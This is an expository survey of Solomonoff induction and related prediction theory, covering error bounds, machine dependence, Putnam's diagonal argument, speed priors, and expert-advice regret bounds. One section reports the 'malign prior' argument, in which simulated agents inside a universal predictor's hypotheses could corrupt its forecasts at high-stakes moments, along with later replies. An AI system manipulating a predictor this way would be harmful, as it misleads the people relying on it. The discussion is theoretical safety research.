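Neither c nor K(M) depends on x. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe this equivalence as well known and examine how exact it is. Sterkenburg states a sharper version, in which the universal machines and the mixtures with computable weights produce exactly the same set of semimeasures. Dominance over all lower semicomputable semimeasures is a weaker property, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports that some semimeasures have it without being such mixtures.

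### The bound

In the mixture, a source μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ln(1/w) is K(μ) ln 2. The general bound for mixtures therefore becomes

expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2 ≈ 0.693 K(μ),

where the squared error in each round is a sum over the possible next symbols. The coin-flip construction adds a constant that doesn't depend on the source.

M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, so M is not an ordinary measure. In *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, Milovanov (2020) gives the missing probability to one of the two symbols. This turns M into an ordinary measure without lowering any string's probability, so dominance still holds and the proof still works.

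If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 693. A round in which the forecast for some symbol is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 69,300. For binary sequences the limit is about 34,700, because the forecast for the other bit value is off by the same amount and the round adds at least 0.02.

Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, also show that the total error is unlikely to be much larger than the bound on its expected value. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The probability that the total reaches ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2). For the 1,000-bit source, the probability of a total of 713 or more is below one in 20,000.

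A stronger result holds for deterministic sources. If M gives probability p to the symbol that comes, then 1 − p ≤ ln(1/p). The sum of 1 − p over all rounds is therefore at most M's total logarithmic loss, which is at most K(μ) ln 2. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound with an added constant. By the halving argument for mixtures, the number of wrong guesses is at most K(μ), so a 1,000-bit deterministic source causes at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

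### What the bound is worth in practice

A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about two lines of program text. For a source that takes a megabyte (8 million bits) to describe, the bound on total squared error is about 5.5 million. That allows a forecast for a binary sequence to be off by 0.1 or more in 277 million rounds.

The bound is useful only when the data are much longer than the description of the source. M's total expected excess logarithmic loss is at most K(μ) bits. For the megabyte source, that is at most 0.008 bits per symbol over a billion binary symbols. Over a million symbols, the bound is 8 bits per symbol, which is useless because a constant forecast of 0.5 loses only 1 bit per symbol.

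K(μ) also includes the complexity of parts of the source that the user may not care about. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a classifier that labels videos as colour or black and white. The labelling rule may be simple, but the bound also includes the complexity of whatever produces the videos. They prove separate bounds for the labels alone.

### Why the weights are 2^(−K)

Any positive weights on the computable sources would give a finite bound for each source. Hutter's 2003 paper on general losses and alphabets argues that the weights 2^(−K) are the best choice up to a constant.

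Let v be another set of weights that add up to at most 1, and suppose that a program of K(v) bits approximates them from below. Anyone who has this program can identify a hypothesis ν with a code of about log₂(1/v(ν)) bits, by giving shorter codes to hypotheses with larger weights. So

K(ν) ≤ log₂(1/v(ν)) + K(v) + c.

Multiplying the inequality by ln 2 turns its left-hand side into the error bound under the weights 2^(−K), and the first term on its right-hand side into the bound under v. Replacing 2^(−K) with v therefore improves the bound by at most (K(v) + c) ln 2 for every source.

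That difference can still be large. Suppose an expert has a list of 1,024 candidate sources, and describing the list takes 300 bits. A mixture with equal weights on the list has a bound of 6.93 nats. For the weights 2^(−K), the theorem guarantees only about 215 nats, plus the constant. Having the list can therefore lower the bound by up to 208 nats, which counts as a constant in the theorem because it is the same for every source on the list.

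The theorem also compares bounds rather than actual errors. Sterkenburg doubts that the theorem supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. M converges because it dominates every computable source, and dominance requires only positive weights. He adds that the same class of predictors can be built from random input other than fair coin flips, and then the link between probability and program length is no longer clear.

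### Dependence on the universal machine

Every K in these bounds is defined relative to a particular universal machine, and some machines give very poor predictors. One such machine reads the first 1,000 bits of its input. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest as a program on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it copies everything after the first 1 to its output. This machine is universal because it can run any program preceded by 1,000 zeros. But it puts nearly all of its prior weight on the hypothesis that the sequence is fair coin tosses.

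A program that prints ones forever takes 20 bits on the ordinary machine and 1,020 bits on the modified one. All the theorems about M apply to the modified machine's predictor, but its forecast stays near 0.5 for roughly the first 1,020 ones, because the coin hypothesis gives n ones a probability of about 2^(−n).

If the source is computable, the choice of universal machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because the predictors for any two machines converge to the source's probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other. This common reply doesn't apply to short sequences, and it depends on the assumption about the source. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

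Another reply is to restrict the theory to "natural" machines. Hutter and Muchnik suggest looking for a class of universal machines with several favourable properties. In 2010, Markus Müller instead considered a random process in which universal computers emulate one another. Contrived computers would come up rarely because they are hard to emulate. He proved that the process has no stationary distribution on the set of all computers, so it can't supply machine-independent weights.

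Sterkenburg objects that the theory's guarantees hold equally for every universal machine, so they cannot justify choosing a particular one. He thinks an argument for that choice would look much like an argument for an ordinary prior assumption about the data. He also doubts that M is a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate, because for any computable predictor one can construct a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the predictor count as an approximation of M.

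### M's forecasts are not computable

M(x) is lower semicomputable, but Sterkenburg shows that M's forecasts are only limit-computable. A user who stops an approximation after an hour generally cannot tell whether the result is within 0.1 of the true forecast. Any computable substitute for M loses the guarantee on some computable sequences.

The philosopher Sven Neth, as Sterkenburg reports, further concludes that two computable approximations of M need not converge to the same forecasts, even when the source is computable. So someone who answers the computability problem by using an approximation can't also rely on convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine.

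### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability under the source is zero. Researchers asked whether every exception is a sequence that looks atypical of its source, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Martin-Löf randomness makes this question precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source μ if it passes every computable statistical test for μ, such as the law of large numbers. Equivalently, by a result of Levin, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some constant for all beginnings x of the sequence.

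Hutter and Muchnik showed that M can fail even on one of these sequences. Milovanov gives a short version of their construction, which treats each infinite binary sequence as the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. Let α be a number that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin and that a program can approximate from below. Let ν spread its probability evenly over the numbers below α. A program can then approximate ν from below too, so ν is one of M's hypotheses.

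Suppose the bits so far match α and α's next bit is 0. Every number that continues with a 1 instead is larger than α, so ν gives 1 a probability of zero and predicts 0 with certainty. The true probability of each bit is one half. Hutter and Muchnik mix ν with any universal semimeasure, using weights of 8/9 and 1/9. The mixture is still universal, but it gives 0 a probability of at least 2/3 whenever α's next two bits are 01. In a random binary sequence, this happens in about a quarter of all rounds.

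This left open whether a better choice of weights would avoid the failure. A mixture that avoided it would have been a natural candidate for the preferred version of M. But Lattimore and Hutter proved that for every universal mixture, there is a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin and on which the forecasts don't converge to one half. They left open whether a universal semimeasure that isn't a mixture could succeed, and this still appears to be open.

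The failure has little practical importance, because a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. Lattimore and Hutter cite Kenshi Miyabe's result that convergence holds on all 2-random sequences, which pass even the randomness tests that a program could run if it could look up whether other programs halt.

Other predictors do converge on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a computable source. Hutter and Muchnik construct one by setting a hypothesis to zero on strings of length n if its probabilities for all strings of that length add up to 1 − 1/n or less, which eventually removes hypotheses that lose probability. The resulting mixture no longer dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and they found no rate of convergence for individual sequences.

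### Predicting from a single program

Milovanov's own predictor forecasts with the single best source at each point instead of averaging over sources. For data x, the best source is the computable Q with the smallest value of 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), which is lower for simpler sources and for those that fit the data better. If the sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable source P, only finitely many sources are simple enough to ever match P's value. Those for which the sequence isn't random eventually have larger values than P, and the forecasts of the rest converge to P's.

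This predictor also has a finite expected total squared error, but Milovanov's bound on it is of order K(P) · 2^(1.5K(P)), while the bound for M is of order K(P). He doesn't know whether the exponential growth is necessary.

A simpler rule is to find the shortest program that prints the data so far and predict whatever it prints next. This works for deterministic sources, but it may learn slowly. Each wrong guess eliminates one program, and there are at most 2^K self-delimiting programs of K bits or fewer, so the rule is guaranteed to make no more than about 2^K wrong guesses, whereas M makes at most K.

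The guarantee does not hold for random sources when the forecasts come from shortest programs. Such a predictor replaces M(x) with 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Program lengths are whole numbers, so each forecast is a power of two, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. Rescaling the forecasts for 0 and 1 to add up to 1 gives values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Neither the raw nor the rescaled forecasts can converge to the probabilities of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, whereas M's can because M averages over many programs.

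### Errors at simple times

M's errors are spread unevenly over time, even on a sequence of zeros. Hutter and Muchnik show that after n − 1 zeros, the probability M gives to a 1 coming next is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This is because a program of roughly K(n) bits, the number needed to specify n, can print n − 1 zeros followed by a 1.

Some large numbers have short descriptions. If 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, takes 10 bits to specify and a typical number of similar size takes 25, M's error in round 2²⁰ is about 33,000 times as large as in a typical round nearby. The number 2 to the power of 2²⁰ has over a million binary digits, but its description is only slightly longer than that of 2²⁰, so M's error in that far later round is not much smaller than in round 2²⁰.

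The total is still finite, because the values 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1. But no computable function that goes to zero can bound the error from above in every round. Such a function would give a computable lower bound on K(n) that grows without limit, which is impossible for the same reason that K is not computable.

### Errors at high-stakes moments

A bound on total error doesn't restrict when the errors happen. In the loss bound for decisions, one unit is the largest loss possible in a single round. For a 1,000-bit source, the bound allows an excess of 1,386 units even if the informed predictor loses nothing. If a few rounds carry very high stakes, M could get all of them wrong without violating the bound.

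In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that programs simulating whole universes containing intelligent agents might cause errors at exactly such moments. A program that prints the true sequence until round n and then departs from it normally has to specify n. If that takes 25 bits, the program has about one 33-millionth of the weight of the program that continues correctly. But agents in a simulated universe could work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions using M, arrange for part of their universe to reproduce that person's data, and change the output at a moment that suits them. The program wouldn't need to specify n, because the agents would choose it.

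Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument and gives reasons to think such programs could be short. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, take very few bits to specify and can produce complex behaviour. Xu thinks agents with preferences would probably appear somewhere in such a universe. In one account, from the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (a reply to Christiano's post), the agents sample civilisations that use Solomonoff induction and prioritise the predictions that are most valuable to corrupt.

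The argument depends on comparing program lengths. A correct program may have to specify the laws of our universe and where the data occur in it, while a manipulated program has to specify the agents' universe and where the machine reads its output. The agents might save bits by aiming only at important data, but if "the data behind an important decision" is a short description, a correct program can use it too, without simulating any agents. Manipulation also reduces the weight left for further manipulation, since a deterministic program that departs from the data is eliminated and no longer affects M's predictions.

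In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than before because of a gap in M's assumptions. M gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the predictor is itself a computation inside the world it predicts, although any real predictor would be one. Wyeth thinks this gap could allow manipulation, but still has many reservations about the argument. One reader guessed in reply that the argument would fail if someone tried to formalise it, and pointed out that any real system would have to use an approximation of M, to which the argument may not apply.

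An approximation with a tight limit on computation couldn't run programs that simulate universes, but that might not remove the problem. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument works without Solomonoff induction. A predictor that never runs such simulations could still give weight to the possibility that they exist and that its own data come from one.

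## Why no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence

Solomonoff's predictor M converges on every computable source, but no program can compute its forecasts. No computable predictor does nearly as well. For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than a coin toss, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

### The diagonal argument

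Let p be a computable predictor. A program can build a sequence against p as follows.

1. Run p on the bits printed so far, starting with the empty string.
2. Print the bit to which p gave the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.
3. Return to step 1.

Against the rule that forecasts (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h ones in n bits, the program runs like this.

| Round | Bits so far | Forecast for a 1 | Bit printed |
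|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 6 | 01010 | 0.429 | 1 |

The result is the alternating sequence 010101…. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the previous bit makes at most one error on this sequence. But if its opening guess is 0, the sequence built against it is 111111…, which the first rule learns quickly. A more sophisticated predictor also fails, but on a more complicated sequence.

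Since p gives each printed bit a probability of at most one half, it loses at least 0.693 nats per round, while a predictor that contains the printing program loses nothing. p's excess loss therefore grows without limit, so p can't satisfy a bound like ln(1/w) for every computable source. If a program can compute p's forecasts only to a chosen precision, a precision of 0.01 is enough, because the printed bit then has a probability of at most 0.51.

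The sequence's program contains a copy of p, so it could print the whole sequence in advance, without waiting for the forecasts made during the game. The name "diagonal" comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite binary sequence. He builds a missing sequence by changing the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on.

### Putnam, Oakes and Dawid

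Putnam published his version in 1963, in *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (reprinted 1979). He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's search for a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam required that the formula eventually give more than even odds to the next instance of any true computable pattern, and that it be computable in a weak sense. He proved that no formula meets both conditions, and concluded that Carnap's project was misguided.

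One of Putnam's examples was the law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to consider only laws under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols before it.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. In his preferred method, a scientist predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data, and eventually settles on the true hypothesis if someone ever proposes it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg develops an objection by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour. No program can generate a list of usable hypotheses that includes every computable one, so the list has to come from outside the method. A Bayesian mixture given the same list would also succeed.

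Statisticians made a similar argument about calibration. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters must be certain, by their own priors, that they will be calibrated. He doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence, but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can be. Suppose that whenever the forecast for rain is x, it rains with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. Then no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given. For example, it rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and 10% of the days with a 90% forecast.

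Dawid concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction, but he still thought that calibration could give meaning to probabilities. In another 1985 paper, *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, he proved that any two series of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion on a sequence must eventually agree. The agreed forecasts can then count as the correct probabilities for that sequence. However, Mark Schervish showed the same year that for uncountably many sequences, no computable forecaster meets this criterion. None of these sequences is computable, because every computable sequence has a computable forecaster that predicts it.

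Dawid replied that such sequences must be rare, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), measures rarity differently. He imagines two players who take turns adding as many bits as they like to a sequence. On each turn, the second player keeps adding the bit the forecaster considers less likely until the average error exceeds 0.25, either on the days with forecasts below one half or on the rest. She can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the forecaster is never calibrated in the long run. In topology, a set is negligible if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, as she does here with the set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated. But this kind of rarity implies little about probability, because a fair coin produces, with probability 1, a sequence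 from a set that is also negligible in this sense.

### Whether Solomonoff's predictor escapes

The diagonal argument doesn't apply directly to M, because no program can carry out step 1. Sterkenburg asks whether M is then the best of all possible predictors, and attributes the argument's apparent failure to apply to M to Levin's use of semimeasures. Suppose a program that always halts could compute a function f(i, x) that gives, for each i, the i-th function in a list of all functions computed by such programs. Then f(x, x) + 1 would also belong on the list, but it would differ from the i-th function at x = i, for every i. If programs may run forever, f(i, i) may have no value and the contradiction disappears. Similarly, no computable measure dominates all other computable measures, but some lower semicomputable semimeasures, including M, dominate all other lower semicomputable semimeasures.

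If every lower semicomputable semimeasure counted as a prediction method, M would do about as well as any other method. Sterkenburg objects that a forecast is a conditional probability, and M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. If a program could approximate them from below, it could search for a number of zeros after which M gives another 0 a probability above one half. The search would succeed because M converges on an endless run of zeros. The program would print those zeros, then a 1, and repeat the search from there. The resulting sequence would be computable, and M would be badly wrong on it infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that M converges on every computable sequence.

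M's forecasts are limit-computable, so one could count all limit-computable predictors as methods, not only the computable ones. But a program that could look up whether other programs halt could run the diagonal construction against any such predictor, and the resulting sequence would also be limit-computable. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises at every higher level of computability and concludes that Putnam was right. In practice, a user has to stop approximating M at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence.

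### Powerful predictors must be complex

A computable predictor might still learn all the simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) works out how complex such a predictor would have to be. His predictors guess one bit at a time, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it.

Suppose that p learns every sequence with complexity of at most n bits. The sequence built against p has a program that consists of p and a fixed number c of extra bits, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c. Since p gets every bit of this sequence wrong, p does not learn it. Its complexity must therefore exceed n, which means that K(p) > n − c.

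Predictors of nearly this complexity exist. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits of data, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds the first of these, in alphabetical order, whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next bit. The programs that don't print forever print only finitely many bits, so once k is large enough, only the h that do will reach k + 1 bits. Any of these that print the wrong sequence will eventually differ from the data, and after that the predictor makes no more errors.

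The predictor must contain the number h, which takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program. No program can compute h from n for every n, because the predictor would then need only enough bits to specify n, far fewer than the lower bound.

Legg shows that for every n there is a single sequence, of about n bits of complexity, that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. He considers a predictor that copies whichever valid predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest errors so far, and makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of what it predicts. Each bit therefore adds an error to the short predictor being copied, so the total for every valid predictor shorter than n bits grows without limit.

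A sequence that is hard to learn must be extremely slow to compute as well as complex. Complexity alone isn't enough, because a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in zeros, however complex its beginning. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can print the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n bits of data, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first one that matches the data. This takes up to about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps, or 5 × 10³⁰ for n = 50. Computing the sequence built against this predictor directly means running the predictor in every round, which takes far more than 2ⁿ steps.

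### Where proofs run out

Legg also argues that mathematicians can't prove how good the most powerful predictors are. In any consistent system of axioms that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity at most n", a program can search through all proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form, and then print p. The program only needs to contain the axioms and n, so if it found a proof, p's complexity would be at most about log₂ n plus a constant. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have complexity at least about n, so for large n no such proof exists. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements have no proof in a given system. Legg estimates that the limit on n is around 1,000 for reasonable axioms and machines.

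The theorem rules out proving, from fixed axioms, that any particular program learns all sequences up to a complexity above the limit. It doesn't rule out proving that such programs exist, as Legg does, or that the predictor above works if the number stored in it is h. Stronger axioms may raise the limit.

Even without this theorem, Legg expects very general predictors to be too complex for much mathematical analysis, so he concludes that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. He takes the theorem to mean that nobody can find the most powerful algorithms by mathematics. This goes further than the theorem, which allows someone to build such a predictor without being able to prove that it works. The theorem also concerns guarantees that cover sequences that are extremely slow to compute. For sequences computable within 2ⁿ steps, Legg gives a short predictor that works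 however complex the sequence is, and he proves this in a paragraph.

### Guarantees for smaller classes

A computable predictor can have a guarantee for a class of sources if the sequence built against it falls outside that class. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, has such a guarantee for tree sources. In a tree source, the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. *A Parallel Two-Pass MDL Context Tree Algorithm for Universal Source Coding* (2014) gives an example of a tree source with four contexts.

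| Most recent bits, latest last | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.98 |
| 001 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.97 |

*On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) describes the algorithm as a mixture over all tree sources up to a chosen depth D. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible trees for D = 10, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them. For each context, it averages two probabilities for the bits that followed it. One comes from a single estimated bias, and the other is the product of the probabilities for the two contexts that are one bit longer. A new bit changes only the D + 1 contexts that match the recent past, so processing n bits takes time proportional to nD, as *Context Tree Switching* (2011) notes.

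The bound follows from dominance, as for other mixtures. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) derives it by keeping only the true tree's term in the mixture. The resulting bound is a constant for the tree plus about half of log₂ n for each context. With D = 10, the bound on the excess for the four-context source is about 47 bits over a million symbols, of which 7 are for the tree.

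For every sequence, the bound limits the algorithm's loss relative to that of the best tree source of depth D or less. On the sequence built against the algorithm, its loss is at least one bit per symbol, so every such tree source must lose almost that much. None of them does much better than assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol. No tree source exactly describes Putnam's law about prime numbers either.

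In 1992, Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman described a predictor whose expected share of errors on any sequence is, in the long run, no higher than that of the best finite-state predictor. A finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states and guesses the next bit from its current state. It can track whether the number of ones so far is even, which can't be worked out from any fixed number of recent bits. Their predictor uses the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts a sequence into the shortest phrases that have not occurred before, such as 0, 1, 01, 010, 10 for the start of 010101…. It counts which bits have followed each partial phrase and randomises its guesses according to the counts.

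The user doesn't have to choose a depth, because the phrases get longer as more data arrives. The predictor needs little computation, but its store of phrases keeps growing, and it can be slow to learn long contexts because each new phrase extends an old one by only one bit. *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences* compares this predictor with one that uses the last k bits, which is a context tree with 2ᵏ leaves.

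Speed priors cover a much larger class. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one that resembles M but divides each program's weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. If a program can estimate the source's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, the loss bound for mixtures still holds. The excess is at most 2Dₙ + 2√(LDₙ), where L is the informed predictor's loss, but Dₙ now grows like log n, because dividing by the running time makes the dominance factor shrink like a power of n. For a deterministic source of this kind, the number of errors is at most of order log n.

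Filan and colleagues show that a program can compute S in doubly exponential time, but not in polynomial time. By the diagonal argument, if the forecasts took only polynomial time to compute, so would the sequence built against them. The predictor would then make an error in every round, which contradicts the bound of about log n errors. An older speed prior by Jürgen Schmidhuber takes exponential time to compute. Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for it on deterministic sequences that take polynomial time to compute, but leave open the case of random sources.

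### Neural networks trained to imitate a mixture

Another approach is to train a neural network to approximate a Bayesian mixture ξ. Developers repeatedly draw a source from a prior, draw a sequence from that source, and adjust the network to reduce its logarithmic loss on the sequence. The expected loss equals the entropy of ξ plus the relative entropy between ξ and the network's forecasts, so it is lowest when the network forecasts exactly as ξ does. This doesn't show that training reaches that optimum. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts only through the symbols it has read.

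Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the method to Solomonoff's predictor in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated training sequences with universal Turing machines to expose networks to a broad range of patterns. They concluded that such data can train networks to learn universal prediction strategies.

A trained network is a computable predictor, so it can't be "universal" in the full sense of succeeding on every computable sequence. A network with a billion 16-bit weights is a program of about 16 billion bits, so it fails to predict some sequence of at most roughly that complexity. If the network reads only the last k bits, each bit of the sequence built to defeat it depends only on the previous k bits, so the sequence eventually repeats forever.

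Li and Teng ask what remains of the mixture's guarantee if training gets close to the optimum but doesn't reach it. Suppose that the network's expected loss is η bits above the minimum. For a source with prior weight w, they prove that the total squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

With w = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.001, this bound is about 1,170, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture. The term η/w is unavoidable, up to a constant factor. Li and Teng show this using a deterministic source whose sequence begins with a string to which the mixture gives a small probability q. They alter the predictor so that, after this string, it forecasts 0.5 for the next N bits of the source's sequence. Training sequences rarely begin with this string, so the change adds at most qN bits to the expected training loss. But on this source the predictor always makes the altered forecasts, and each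 adds one half to the squared error. If q is 2⁻²⁰, an increase of 0.001 bits in training loss allows 1,048 bad forecasts.

Averaged over sources drawn from the training prior, the extra error is at most 0.693η, or about 0.0007 in this example. A network can therefore have a very low average error and still fail on rare sources. If developers reserve a share λ of the training sequences for an important family of sources, the extra error averaged over that family is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before.

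Changing the universal machine can greatly weaken the guarantee for an approximate predictor. If a program of c bits is enough to translate between the two machines in either direction, η in the bound grows by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, which is about a trillion for c = 20.

Li and Teng also consider networks trained on a finite number of sequences. Such a network may give probability zero to something absent from its training data, which can make its expected relative entropy infinite. Its average squared error is still bounded, and the bound's term for limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The result requires test sequences of the same length as the training sequences. Li and Teng proved these results but did not test them on trained networks.

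Experiments have also measured which functions neural networks tend to compute before training. In 2025 work that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which functions of bits the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often, with probabilities that roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg considers the finding possibly significant but doubts that the comparison explains why networks predict well. This bias towards one computable kind of simplicity, like any such bias, suits some data and not others.

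## Regret bounds that assume no source at all

Every computable predictor does no better than a coin toss on some sequence, but the methods it is compared with may do no better on that sequence. A predictor can therefore have a guarantee on every sequence if it is compared with the best method on a fixed list. This approach is called prediction with expert advice, and its theorems don't assume that a source generates the data.

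### Competing with a list of experts

An expert is anything that gives advice in every round, such as a forecaster, a program or the rule "always guess 1". In each of n rounds, the predictor picks one of N experts at random, with probabilities it chooses, and follows that expert's advice. It then sees every expert's loss, which lies between 0 and 1. If the experts guess bits, this is the 0-1 loss. The predictor's regret is measured against the expert with the lowest total loss over all n rounds.

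*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) makes no assumptions about how the bits arise and takes expectations only over the predictor's random choices. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) describes the problem as a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary, both of whom may randomise. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and all previous play, but not the learner's current random draw.

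### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm has three steps.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow each expert with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of an expert whose loss was ℓ by e^(−ηℓ), and return to step 2.

The positive number η is the learning rate. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) lists Hedge and Randomized Weighted Majority as other names for the algorithm. The textbook *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the algorithm's low regret perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning.

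The proof tracks the total weight of all experts. Let L be the predictor's expected total loss and L* the best expert's total loss.

1. The best expert ends with weight e^(−ηL*). The other weights are positive, so the final total is at least e^(−ηL*).
2. Each round multiplies the total by the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the experts, taken with the predictor's own probabilities. If the predictor's expected loss in that round is m, this average is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8).
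3. The total starts at N, so after n rounds it is at most N e^(−ηL + nη²/8).
4. Comparing the two limits on the final total and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηn/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / n), where it equals √((n/2) ln N).

Step 1 keeps one term of a sum and drops the rest, as does the proof of dominance for Bayesian mixtures. Step 2 is Hoeffding's lemma. The logarithm of the average, as a function of η, has value zero and slope −m at η = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4, so the function exceeds its tangent at η = 0 by at most η²/8.

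With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or 1.9% of the rounds. The learning rate is 0.074, so a wrong guess reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. Doubling the list to 2,048 experts raises the bound only to 195. The bound applies to expected loss. The actual loss over the 10,000 rounds can be higher by chance, but with probability at least 99% it exceeds the sum of each round's expected loss by at most 152.

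The learning rate in step 5 depends on n, which the predictor may not know. *Online Learning with Many Experts* instead uses √(8 ln N / t) in round t. The experts can also start with unequal weights w(i) that add up to 1, in which case ln(1/w(i)) replaces ln N in the bound for expert i. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) applies this to an infinite list of experts, with η = 1/√n. The regret to expert i is then at most √n (ln(1/w(i)) + 1/8). For an expert with weight 1/1024, that is about 706 over 10,000 rounds, which is higher than 186 because this learning rate is not tuned to any particular expert.

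If the best expert loses little, the regret can be much smaller. Hutter quotes a bound of 2.8 ln N + 4√(L* ln N) from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. With N = 1,024 experts, the best of which loses L* = 100 in total, this bound is about 125 however long the game lasts. The general bound is 1,862 after a million rounds.

### Logarithmic loss

Under logarithmic loss, experts give probabilities for the next symbol, and the predictor can average these forecasts instead of picking one. The loss is unbounded, so Hoeffding's lemma doesn't apply, but the same argument gives a better regret bound.

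With η = 1, the factor e^(−ℓ) is the probability the expert gave the symbol, so the weight update is Bayes' rule and the algorithm is the Bayesian mixture with equal prior weights. After n rounds, the total weight divided by N is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. Step 1 of the proof is then the dominance inequality, so the regret is at most ln N for a game of any length.

Squared loss on bits also allows a bound that doesn't grow with n. Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which combines forecasts in a slightly different way, has a regret of at most half of ln N.

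### Why the square root is unavoidable

For losses between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(n ln N) over n rounds with N experts. The proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets each expert's loss in each round to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin flip. Past losses then carry no information about future ones, so any predictor has an expected total loss of n/2. Each expert also has an expected total loss of n/2, but regret is measured against whichever expert turns out best, and that expert's expected loss is lower by an amount that grows as √(n ln N).

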